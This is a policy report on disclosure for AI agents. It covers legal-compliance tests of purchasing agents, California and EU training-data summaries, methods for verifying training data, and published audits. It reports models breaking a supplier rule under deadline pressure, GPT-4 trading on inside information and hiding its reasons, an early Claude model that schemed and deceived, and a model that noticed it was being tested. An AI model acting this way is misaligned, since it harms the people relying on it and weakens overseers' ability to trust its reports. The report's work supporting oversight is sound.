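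Pressure from within the company reduced compliance more. In these tests, the prompt mentioned the regulation as a fact, without the word "requires". When the prompt also included a manager's general permission to choose any supplier, compliance was zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. An urgent deadline reduced compliance the most. With a deadline and a small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time.

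The researchers also tested a remedy very close to the sentence "complies with applicable law". They added "you must follow all applicable laws and regulations regardless of user request" to the system prompt. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Firm rule, no fine | Firm rule, small fine | Deadline | Deadline, with the instruction to obey all laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
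| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 9% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 0% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 0% | 8% |

Under deadline pressure, the instruction fully restored compliance only in Qwen. None of the other eleven models exceeded 45% compliance. The instruction worked better against other kinds of pressure, but its effect varied. Averaged over all nine kinds of pressure at the two lowest levels of enforcement, it raised Grok's compliance by 76 percentage points and GLM's by 7.

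Although some outside influences reduced compliance, others improved it. Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt mentioned that another company had been fined. Some models also corrected themselves when a user asked them to double-check.

These figures do not give a failure rate for any product on sale. The experiment covered one regulation and one kind of purchase, and the assistant only made recommendations to an employee. Anyone can download ten of the twelve models, and none of the twelve was a Claude model or a flagship from OpenAI. With 25 runs, a single result can easily be off by ten percentage points. The paper's headline finding, that overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, counts as "violations" some choices that the prompt expressly allowed, because a third of the conditions told the assistant that the rule was not mandatory.

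Even so, the experiment shows that an agent given a legal rule, and even a general order to obey the law, may still break the rule under ordinary business pressure. The shop's instruction to keep the shelves full and pay as little as possible creates cost pressure and urgency, the two pressures most effective at getting agents to break the rule. A builder that tested its agent only with patient customers would miss this. Readers also could not have predicted the results from the developers' descriptions of their training, because models with similar descriptions ended up at opposite extremes. A disclosure therefore needs both an account of how the developer trained the model and test results for the assembled agent, with the pressures listed.

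Logs would help too. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the assistant mentioned the rule in its explanation and then recommended an uncertified supplier anyway, so a reviewer could have caught most of them. But agents do not always leave such clear evidence. Okamoto and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure from its manager, traded on inside information and then hid its reasons. Strict prohibitions made this less common but did not stop it.

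Better tests are still at an early stage. Kolt and colleagues say existing benchmarks cover narrow areas, such as EU data protection law, and warn that developers may train models to do well on a benchmark without making them more lawful. They recommend adding red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail. Hernandez Delgado proposes a broader benchmark that would also detect whether an agent obeys the law in some contexts but not others.

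### Objections

Many legal questions have no agreed answer, so a developer that says its agent obeys the law may be claiming more certainty than the law provides. Kolt and colleagues reply that all rules written in ordinary language have this problem, including model specs, and that law at least has courts, precedents and methods of interpretation to deal with it. Models may also handle vague standards better than expected. In a study described in the workshop report, people and language models judging negligence both gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its costs and benefits. But a model can agree with typical jurors and still be wrong, and a test written for French law may not show how well an agent follows the law in Ohio. The objection about uncertainty is strongest against a developer that claims general compliance, and much weaker against one that reports how often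 its agent invents a quotation, which is dishonest under almost any reading of the law.

A published list could also show dishonest users what an agent does not check for. For example, a dishonest shop could learn from the sample disclosure that the agent does not check for tax offences. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to want henchmen, and these customers could use the disclosures to find the agent with the fewest legal constraints. Laws are public, so naming the ones an agent follows gives away little. The builder's methods for detecting violations are more sensitive, so it could publish the areas of law and the failure rates but show the methods only to auditors or a regulator. The gaps would be harder to hide, because honest customers need to know about them. A legal minimum, such as requiring every purchasing agent to obey fraud and sanctions law, would at least stop builders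 from competing to cover less than that.

A supplier could also use the disclosure against the builder in court, for example by citing the 1.7% failure rate. That risk gives builders a reason to test less and write vaguely, so a duty to disclose would work well only if it also specified the tests. Lawmakers could protect honest mistakes, as SB 53 does for reasonable statements made in good faith. Kolt and colleagues add that an agent that obeys the law should expose its builder to fewer lawsuits.

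Some critics have the opposite worry, that developers will use talk of law-abiding agents to escape responsibility. Several participants in the 2025 workshop feared that treating agents as legal actors would draw attention away from the companies that make them. Hernandez Delgado warns that the idea could become a "liability tool" that rewards the appearance of lawful behaviour. A statute could address this by stating that a legal-design disclosure is never a defence for harm the agent causes. Kolt and colleagues similarly insist that legal alignment, their term for designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods, does not absolve developers or users.

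The hardest objection is that some laws are unjust. Kolt and colleagues are clear that an agent should not help carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, but they are less sure about, for example, a tax law that mainly harms a minority with little political power. Letting an agent pick which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law, but an agent that never resists could serve an oppressive government very efficiently. They suggest international human rights law as a possible standard for such cases. Always obeying a reasonable law can also cause harm, as when a self-driving car refuses to exceed the speed limit on the way to a hospital.

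A disclosure would show who had answered these questions and how, though it would not settle them. A company might list its human rights exceptions so that customers, legislators and critics could debate them. But a company that wants to sell its agent in a repressive country will probably be reluctant to publish which of that country's laws the agent will break. This matters far more for a police agent than for a shopping agent.

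### The gap in the EU Code

Chan points out that the EU's Code of Practice does not include failure to follow the law among the systemic risks it specifies, so companies that have signed its safety chapter do not have to test whether their models obey the law. They may still have to assess some unlawful behaviour if it is relevant to a risk the Code does specify. For example, a model's tendency to deceive people is relevant to the specified risk of harmful manipulation.

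So a signatory could send the AI Office a spec that tells its model to obey the law, with no evidence that the model does so. Kolt and colleagues report that most of their proposed measures, including tests of legal compliance and disclosure of legal data, are also missing from prominent US and EU regulations. The company that built the shop's agent does not provide a general-purpose model, so it would not have to send the AI Office a spec.

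## What does a training data disclosure reveal?

Readers of the disclosures that developers publish today can learn which broad kinds of data went into a model, but can rarely find out whether a particular website, book or picture did. California and the EU both require a public summary of training data, with California's law covering more companies and the EU's requiring more detail. The largest developers have responded to both laws mostly in general terms.

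### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish documentation about the data used to train generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for the public. The law applies to companies and models of any size, and to free services. Developers must post the documentation online before they offer a new system to Californians, and again before any update that materially changes what the system does or how well it works. The requirement also covers systems released since the start of 2022.

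The law has no threshold, so it could apply to the thirty-person firm that built the shop's purchasing agent, if the firm also sells the agent in California. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, advises companies that materially modify someone else's model to check whether they are covered. If the builder fine-tuned the model on records of past negotiations, it would probably have to describe those records. If it wrote only a scaffold, it would have much less to describe, because the law covers only data that the developer itself used. But the statute counts testing as training, so the builder might have to describe its test negotiations.

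The documentation must include a high-level summary that covers twelve topics:

- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- **Content:** the number of data points (a range will do), their types, and whether they include material protected by intellectual property law, personal information or aggregate consumer information.
- **Dates:** the period of collection, and when the developer first used the data.
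- **Use:** how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or changed them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning artificial data generated from other data.

The law exempts systems used only for security, systems used only to fly aircraft in US airspace, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that AB2013 does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. This vagueness came from negotiations over the bill. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how legislators replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary" after industry groups objected, and later let developers give the number of data points as a range.

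AB 2013 also has no penalty clause. The Attorney General would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business practices, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under the same statute only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they can win a court order or restitution but no penalty. An artist would find it harder to show that she lost money because of the missing disclosure than because of the copying. Sokhansanj reported that, as of January 2026, the Attorney General had issued no guidance and brought no case. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the state's Justice Department requested money in the 2025–26 budget to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. The law remains in force while xAI challenges it in federal court.

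### What companies filed in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a short page that covers all of the company's public systems. OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the size as trillions of tokens. Google's statement is also short and covers everything from Search to YouTube to Gemini. Google acknowledges that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Popular AI reports that xAI also names only broad groups of sources.

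Of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic filings that Shen and colleagues compared, Anthropic's has the most detail. It attempts every topic and describes some of the company's methods for acquiring and processing data. Smaller companies can be quite direct. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the statute's topics by number and mentions "synthetic distilled data", which suggests that the company trained on another model's output.

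A shop that reads these pages learns that its agent's underlying model was probably trained on copyrighted work and some personal information, which it could have guessed without them. When one page covers every product, the shop also can't tell which data went into the model it uses. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the filings they examined is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

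### The EU template

The EU asks more precise questions. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a form that every developer of a general-purpose model, including open models, must complete. The form covers all stages of training, including post-training, but not material that a model only retrieves while in use, such as a supplier's online catalogue.

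The developer gives the amount of text, images, audio and video in one of three size bands each. It also explains how it respects website owners' refusals and removes illegal content. To protect trade secrets, the Commission asks for different amounts of detail about different sources:

- **Public datasets:** the name of each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
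- **Licensed data:** whether the developer has any licences and for which types of media, but not who granted them.
- **Other private data:** names only if they are already publicly known.
- **Scraped websites:** the names of the crawlers (programs that collect web pages), how they behave, the dates, and a list of the domain names in the top 10% by amount of content taken. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
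- **User data:** whether the developer used any, and from which products.
- **Synthetic data:** the names of any models on the market that generated it, and a general description of any others.

The rule on domain names is the most demanding. A large developer that scraped ten million domains would have to list a million of them. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain. The AI Office may check that a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular work.

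### What companies filed in the EU

The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Question | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
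| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | None named | Common Crawl; unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Licensed data | Ticks neither yes nor no; describes "broad partnerships" | Yes | Yes |
| Crawler and dates | GPTBot, March 2013 to May 2026 | xAI Web Crawler, January 2024 to June 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Top domain names | Kinds of site | Kinds of site | Kinds of site, and endings such as ".com" |
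| User data | Use of ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Use of Grok, subject to opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions that users allow or report; staff use of internal models |
| Models that generated data | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6; unnamed internal and third-party models | "Grok" and unnamed internal models | Types of model, no names |
| Other sources | Examples of office work made with professionals | Data made by xAI and third parties | Acquired physical texts |

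None of the three listed its top domain names. OpenAI mentions academic and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and "region-specific portals", and xAI gives almost the same list in almost the same words. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific sites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version they used. Each version contains different pages, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone which pages were in the training data.

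Some answers are puzzling. OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. According to Popular AI, OpenAI says in its California summary that it began collecting data around 2018. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as older pages that someone else collected, but OpenAI doesn't give one.

The size bands are too wide to be much use. Maynard compared eleven filings in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found six in the top band for text, including those for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model from Hugging Face with three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

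The types of data source are more informative. Meta, OpenAI and xAI reported using all six types that Maynard compared: public, licensed, other private, crawled, user and synthetic data. The Swiss AI Initiative reported that it used only public datasets for its Apertus model, and Bria AI reported that it used only licensed images for its image generator. A business that fears a copyright claim could reasonably choose Bria. Nobody outside the developers has audited these answers.

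### How good are the summaries?

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) grade the summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They ask up to 242 questions about each one and score every answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. They then weight the results to produce one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. By January 2026 they had found only four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus received an A and an A+, while Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model received a D and an F. Microsoft's answer to the template's question about public data was that it follows all laws on personal information.

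Many more summaries appeared as the August start of enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now counts 80 summaries, of which the lab has graded 64. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5's got a C and a D+, and Grok 4.5's got a C for both.

These grades measure how clearly and fully a developer completed the form, not whether the answers are true. They also favour developers with simple data. Bria did well partly because the template requires very little information about licensed material.

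The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. The list is preliminary, and summaries can be hard to find. The listed models include Claude Haiku 4.5, which filed the false murder tip, and models from IBM and Writer, the two companies that scored highest in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company can evidently be open with researchers without publishing the summary that the law requires.

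### Which disclosure serves which aim?

Even a perfect filing might not answer a reader's question. Shen and colleagues call the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes developers disclose the "specification gap". They divide data transparency into levels:

- **Description (level 1):** facts about the datasets, such as their size and sources (1a), and about the supply chain, such as consent, licences and the people who labelled the data (1b).
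- **Membership query (2a):** someone submits a document and learns whether it is in the training data.
- **Partial access (2b):** someone can examine samples or other portions of the data.
- **Full access (2c):** someone can examine all of it.

AB 2013 and the EU template both stop at description. The table, adapted from Shen and colleagues, shows which questions that can answer.

| Aim | Question | Least disclosure needed | Do the two laws require it? |
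|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Did the developer use personal data at all? | Description | Partly |
| Privacy | Did it use mine? | Membership query | No |
| Copyright | Did it license its data? | Description | Partly |
| Copyright | Did it use my work? | Membership query | No |
| Data quality | Did the data come from varied sources? | Description | Partly |
| Data quality | Does the data represent people like my customers? | Large random sample or full access | No |
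| Untainted tests | Did the developer remove test questions from the data? | Description | Only in general terms, if at all |
| Untainted tests | Is this test question in the data? | Membership query | No |

A description of the training data is enough for some purposes. The shop might want to know whether its agent judges pan prices using outdated data, and the EU template requires the date of the newest data, which is August 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. But a description will not help someone who wants to know about a particular document, as people in copyright or privacy disputes usually do.

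More access to training data would not always help either. Shen and colleagues point out that a model trained on representative data can still treat people unfairly, and that a developer can correct for unrepresentative data by giving some examples more weight. A customer who cares about fair treatment would often learn more from tests of the finished model.

Leaked test questions can distort figures on behaviour as well as scores for ability, including the failure rate from the builder's 1,500 simulated negotiations.

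### One drawing

Suppose an illustrator drew a copper saucepan in 2021, posted the drawing on her website and licensed it to a picture agency. She wants to know whether OpenAI trained a model on it.

California's AB 2013 does little to help an artist find out whether OpenAI trained on her drawing. According to OpenAI's California summary, the company uses public data and data from partners, and her drawing could be in either. Popular AI considers the same problem for an illustrator and xAI's Grok. It concludes that a summary may give the illustrator a dataset and a range of dates to check, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

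She learns from the EU filing that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot, so she can look for it in her website's visitor records and instruct it not to visit in future. She also learns that OpenAI used text from Common Crawl, though OpenAI mentions no other material from that archive. She can search the archive for her site, but without knowing which version OpenAI used, she can't tell whether it used the copy she finds.

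If OpenAI had listed its domain names as the template asks, the list might well have included the agency's large site, but her own small site might have fallen below the top 10%. She could ask OpenAI whether it scraped her site, but it doesn't have to reply. If the agency had licensed its collection to OpenAI, the template would only require OpenAI to tick the box for licensed images. Even proof that GPTBot visited her page would not show that the drawing passed OpenAI's filters.

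With a membership query, she would upload the drawing and be told whether it was in the training data. The system would have to recognise near copies, because the agency's version may be smaller, cropped or stamped with a logo, and someone would have to decide how close a match must be. A yes would give her good reason to ask for payment or see a lawyer, although it would not settle whether the training was lawful. If the answer was no, she would have to trust OpenAI unless an independent body could inspect the data.

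No current AI transparency law requires such a service. Shen and colleagues warn that it could be expensive and reveal how a developer trains its models. A competitor could submit thousands of documents and work out much of the training data from the replies, so the operator would probably have to limit queries or require proof of ownership.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would have come close to giving copyright owners a right to know whether their works were in a developer's training data. As introduced, it would have let them sue a developer that failed to give them the required list or notice, for the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses. According to Wu (2025), in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*, an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers in December 2025 not to make developers disclose this information to copyright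 holders.

Privacy law already gives people some rights to ask what data a company holds on them, but these rights have not worked well for training data. Researchers at two Californian universities sent such requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the responses addressed the question about training data, according to the Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

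### Why outsiders can't easily check

The illustrator might try to skip the paperwork and ask the model to draw her saucepan. If it draws something quite different, she has learned almost nothing about whether it was trained on her work. Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly with each example rather than storing the example for retrieval. A model can learn from a picture or text, or even memorise it, without reproducing it. Shen and colleagues note that even determined attempts to extract training data recover only part of it.

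A close match between a model's output and a text doesn't prove that the model trained on that text either. The same text often appears in several places, so a model that recites a recipe may have learned it from any of many sites. In 2025 Liu and colleagues showed that language models can complete passages word for word that were not in their training data, by assembling them from fragments and similar texts. A dishonest developer could use this to pass an inspection. It could train on altered copies of a book that share no long run of words with the original, so that an inspector searching for exact phrases would find nothing.

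Omissions are harder to detect than false claims. When a developer says it used a certain dataset, an outsider who has the dataset can look for signs that the model was trained on it. But the outsider has to guess what to look for if the developer leaves a dataset out, so a private email archive that nobody has heard of could stay hidden indefinitely. A model also contains no record of whether people consented to the use of their data or what the developer paid the workers who labelled it. Regulators have to learn those facts from documents and from complaints by people who were involved.

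### Technical ways to check

**Membership inference** relies on a model's tendency to predict its training text better than similar text it has never seen. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each word of a document and compares the result with documents that it can't have trained on. The signal from a single document is often faint, and ordinary phrases are predictable anyway. In 2024 Maini and colleagues proposed combining the signals from a whole collection of documents. This could help a publisher with 10,000 articles more than an illustrator with one drawing.

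Owners must add **canaries and data watermarks** before a developer collects the data. A canary is a unique marker hidden in the data, such as a random string. Suppose a news site puts one on thousands of its pages. Later it measures how predictable that string is to a model, compared with 999 other random strings it never published. If the model had not trained on the pages, the published string would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most predictable. Wei, Wang and Jia proposed a test of this kind in 2024. The test doesn't work for material that is already online without a marker. A developer may also remove the markers when it cleans the data, and the test usually requires word probabilities, which not every company provides.

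**Cryptographic proof** needs the developer's cooperation. Before training, the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its dataset, which reveals nothing about the content but would change if anyone altered the data. It then proves mathematically that each step of training used only that dataset. An auditor who had seen the dataset could be sure that the developer had not secretly trained on other data. Hardware-signed attestation might serve a similar purpose, and could also confirm a published system prompt.

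These methods are still research topics. Proofs for very large models would need much more efficient techniques. Fingerprints match only exact copies, so a cropped version of the illustrator's drawing would have a completely different fingerprint. A 2023 paper by Fang and colleagues, cited by Shen and colleagues, described one early method, proof-of-learning, as "currently more broken than you think".

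For now, the most reliable check is to inspect the data itself, which a US court has allowed the plaintiffs to do in a copyright case against OpenAI. Shen and colleagues warn that a simple search for matching phrases would miss paraphrases and translations. They recommend that legislatures only require disclosures that can be verified, or else set up a way to verify them.

### What agents learn from

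A model may learn what a purchase order is from web pages, but it learns to carry out long tasks mostly in post-training. Typically, the model attempts tasks in practice environments, such as a simulated shop or a copy of a company's software, and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. If the grader in a simulated market rewarded low prices without checking whether the buyer was honest, the shop's agent might have learned to invent rival offers.

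Little of this appears in the EU filings. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of "real-world knowledge work", and uses synthetic data for purposes such as reasoning and coding. Anthropic mentions the prompts and preference data that it used in reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts. xAI says only that it and others create data "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". None of the three companies describes a practice environment, the number or kinds of tasks, or what counted as success.

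This is partly due to the template, which covers data that a developer collected or had made but has no question about environments. It includes a question about training on the output of "another AI model", but an agent practising in a simulated shop trains on its own attempts. AB 2013 covers "datasets", which raises the same difficulty. A developer could therefore answer every question honestly without mentioning the part of training that most affects an agent's conduct. The template could include a box for the kinds of environment, the kinds of task and what the graders rewarded. Developers would probably resist giving much detail, since their training methods are among their most valuable secrets.

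Disclosures about user records have a similar gap. OpenAI discloses that it may train on people's use of Codex, its coding agent, and Anthropic discloses that it may train on coding sessions with permission. But the template's section on user data leaves out customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. A small builder that fine-tunes a model also usually has no duty to file a summary in the EU. If the purchasing agent's builder trained it on customers' past negotiations, only California's law would be likely to require the builder to disclose this. Those records would include emails from suppliers as well as shops, and suppliers have no account through which to opt out.

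Developers also train models on the output of other models, and a new model may pick up an older one's behaviours along with its skills. OpenAI names three of its own models as sources but also used "third-party models" that it does not identify. Anthropic mentions language models and speech-to-text models without naming any. A builder that knew which older model had generated the training examples could check the new model for the older one's known faults.

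### Why admitting a source is risky

A developer that names a source of training data gives the source's owner a reason to sue. Shen and colleagues argue that a company may rationally prefer to break AB 2013, because the penalty for not disclosing is much smaller than the possible cost of a copyright or privacy case. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while US copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. Naming another company's model as a source is also risky. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to use its models' output to build competing models, although it is unclear how far a court would enforce that.

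AI Accountability Lab found that the filed training data summaries did not include any of the data sources in current lawsuits over AI training. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summaries about which domains it had scraped. The omission doesn't prove that Anthropic used Reddit's data, but a proper list of domain names would have helped to settle the question.

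Legal risk also encourages developers to use vague wording. Google's "may include" would be true of almost any large dataset, and nobody could sue over it. The most informative summaries tend to come from developers with the least legal risk, such as Bria, which licenses its images. A vague summary is therefore not evidence that the data was free of legal problems.

A legislature could reduce the risk by sending the details only to a regulator, or by barring plaintiffs from using a summary in court. Either change would probably make developers more candid. But the EU requires the summary partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights, and the illustrator would lose the evidence she was looking for. The EU has relied on larger penalties instead. A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover could outweigh the fear of a lawsuit, if developers expect the AI Office to impose it. The office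 is investigating whether developers are complying with the duty to publish summaries, according to AI Accountability Lab, which cites the news site Euractiv. If it rejects "region-specific portals" as an answer to a question about domain names, the next summaries could be much more useful.

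## What do published audit results show?

Published audit results usually show that an outside body examined an AI system or company, and they give its conclusions in general terms. They rarely include enough detail for a reader to judge how well the examination was done. Very few concern agents. The AI Agent Index found no published information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 products it covered. Older laws on hiring software and social networks provide better evidence of what happens when publication is compulsory.

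### Tests, audits and security certificates

People use the word "audit" for examinations that answer quite different questions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or company, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim. Their proposed audits would combine the two and draw on information that the company does not publish. (Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems, so the group has an interest in seeing more of them.)

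| Examination | Question it answers | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a model or agent | How does this system behave under these conditions? | The ability to send it tasks; ideally also versions without safety filters, and the model's written reasoning |
| Audit of company practice | Does the company do what its safety framework or spec promises? | Internal documents, records of decisions, unpublished results and interviews with staff |
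| Security report or certificate, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | Does the company protect its systems and its customers' data? | Security policies, system settings and access records, but not necessarily the model |

SOC 2 is an accountant's report, not a certificate. The company describes its own controls and chooses which of five subjects the report covers, though security is compulsory. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also assesses how well they worked over several months, but neither covers an agent's honesty.

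Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a newer product that comes closer to what the shop needs. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance services, so her enthusiasm is to be expected, but quarterly tests suit products that change as often as agents do.

Even a competent audit can mislead readers who think it covered more than it did. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A company may submit its safest system while running a riskier one elsewhere, or change the settings after the audit. It may protect its public product well but leave the underlying model easy to steal. Safe components can also form an unsafe system, for example when a developer connects a model that rarely lies in conversation to a payment service and tells it to negotiate hard.

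### From a full report to a press release

In the sample disclosure for the purchasing agent, the agent made false statements in 6 of 1,500 simulated negotiations. Suppose an outside auditor had produced these results. The builder could publish them in four ways.

| What the builder publishes | Example | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of an audit | "An independent firm audited our agent in October." | What the firm examined, and whether it found problems |
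| The opinion | "The agent followed its spec in all material respects." | How often the agent lied, and what the auditor considered "material" |
| A summary | "The agent made false statements in 0.4% of simulated negotiations." | That five of the six occurred among the 300 urgent negotiations |
| The full report | Methods, version tested, all results, exclusions and recommendations | What is in the raw records, and whether the agent has changed since |

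The supplier would need at least a detailed summary. Companies have some good reasons to publish less. Brundage and colleagues would accept a summary or redacted version for the public, with the full report going to the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator. The auditor could reduce the loss of information by stating whether the redactions would change a reader's conclusions.

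Readers may also miss problems that the company fixed during the audit. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work with companies and let them correct faults before publication. This is good for safety, but a favourable final report then describes the repaired system. Unless the auditor also lists what it first found, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was careful or relied on the auditor to catch its mistakes.

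### Who chooses, pays and edits?

The company being examined usually chooses and pays the outside evaluators. It can also influence the timing, scope and publication of their work, because they depend on it for access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators work under confidential contracts written for each evaluation. Some system cards mention outside testers without naming them.

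METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, stated in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. METR said its other published reports had not required such approval. Readers can't tell whether the approval process changed the report. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the catastrophic risks it had examined, relying partly on OpenAI's own answers to questions about training.

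Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about financial auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI could easily have the same problem, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models. An auditor that lost one of them as a client might lose a large part of its income.

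The paper proposes several safeguards:

- Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine.
- Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.
- People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job.
- Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions.

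It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Desai adds that readers should question an auditor's objectivity if it helped design the controls it is assessing. An audit paid for by the company can still be sound, but the published report should state who paid, who set the scope and who could change the text.

### Outside reports on frontier models

The outside reports published so far are mostly tests of models, with a few reviews of a company's reasoning about risk. Some have contained unwelcome findings. In May 2025, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic trained the model further before release.

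That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed, and each published its findings. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than Claude models did. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. Competitors have the skill to find faults in each other's models and little reason to hide them, though they are hardly neutral.

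METR also reviewed an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work, and agreed that the risk was very low. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their levels. They add that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed.

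Testing may be getting harder, though. Anthropic reported in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that Apollo had tested an early version of the model in 2026. The model said so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo did not think the results would provide much evidence about its alignment. If a company publishes an outside examiner's refusal to give an opinion, readers can learn as much from that as from an opinion.

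Brundage and colleagues surveyed AI assessments up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary customers. The assessments were one-off, and few covered company practices such as who could delay a release. Companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them.

### Grading the assurance

Anyone who reads that a system was "independently audited" needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In the table, white-box access means the auditor can inspect a model's internal workings, and grey-box access means the auditor can see some of them.

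| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could detect | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal information | Some honest mistakes about that system | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | More mistakes, including in company practice; probably not fraud | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
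| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any area of concern | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | Any deception large enough to matter | Not yet |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, for example, an auditor would repeat some of a company's own tests to confirm that the company ran them as described, and would use statistical signatures to check that customers get the same model the auditor examined.

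The levels indicate how confident the auditor is in its findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could find with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Companies might still advertise a high level as a good result, so a published report would need to state the level and the finding together.

The proposal is also a poor fit for the shop's supplier. It focuses on companies that train frontier models or significantly extend what they can do, and leaves out those that only build on other companies' systems. A company that adds new tools to a model might or might not be covered. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That is a sensible reason to start with model developers, but it doesn't justify leaving out downstream companies.

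### From California's draft to the White House Accord

A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to assess whether they were following their own safety protocols. Legislators dropped this requirement before the final vote. The enacted law only requires large developers to describe the role of outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can report that.

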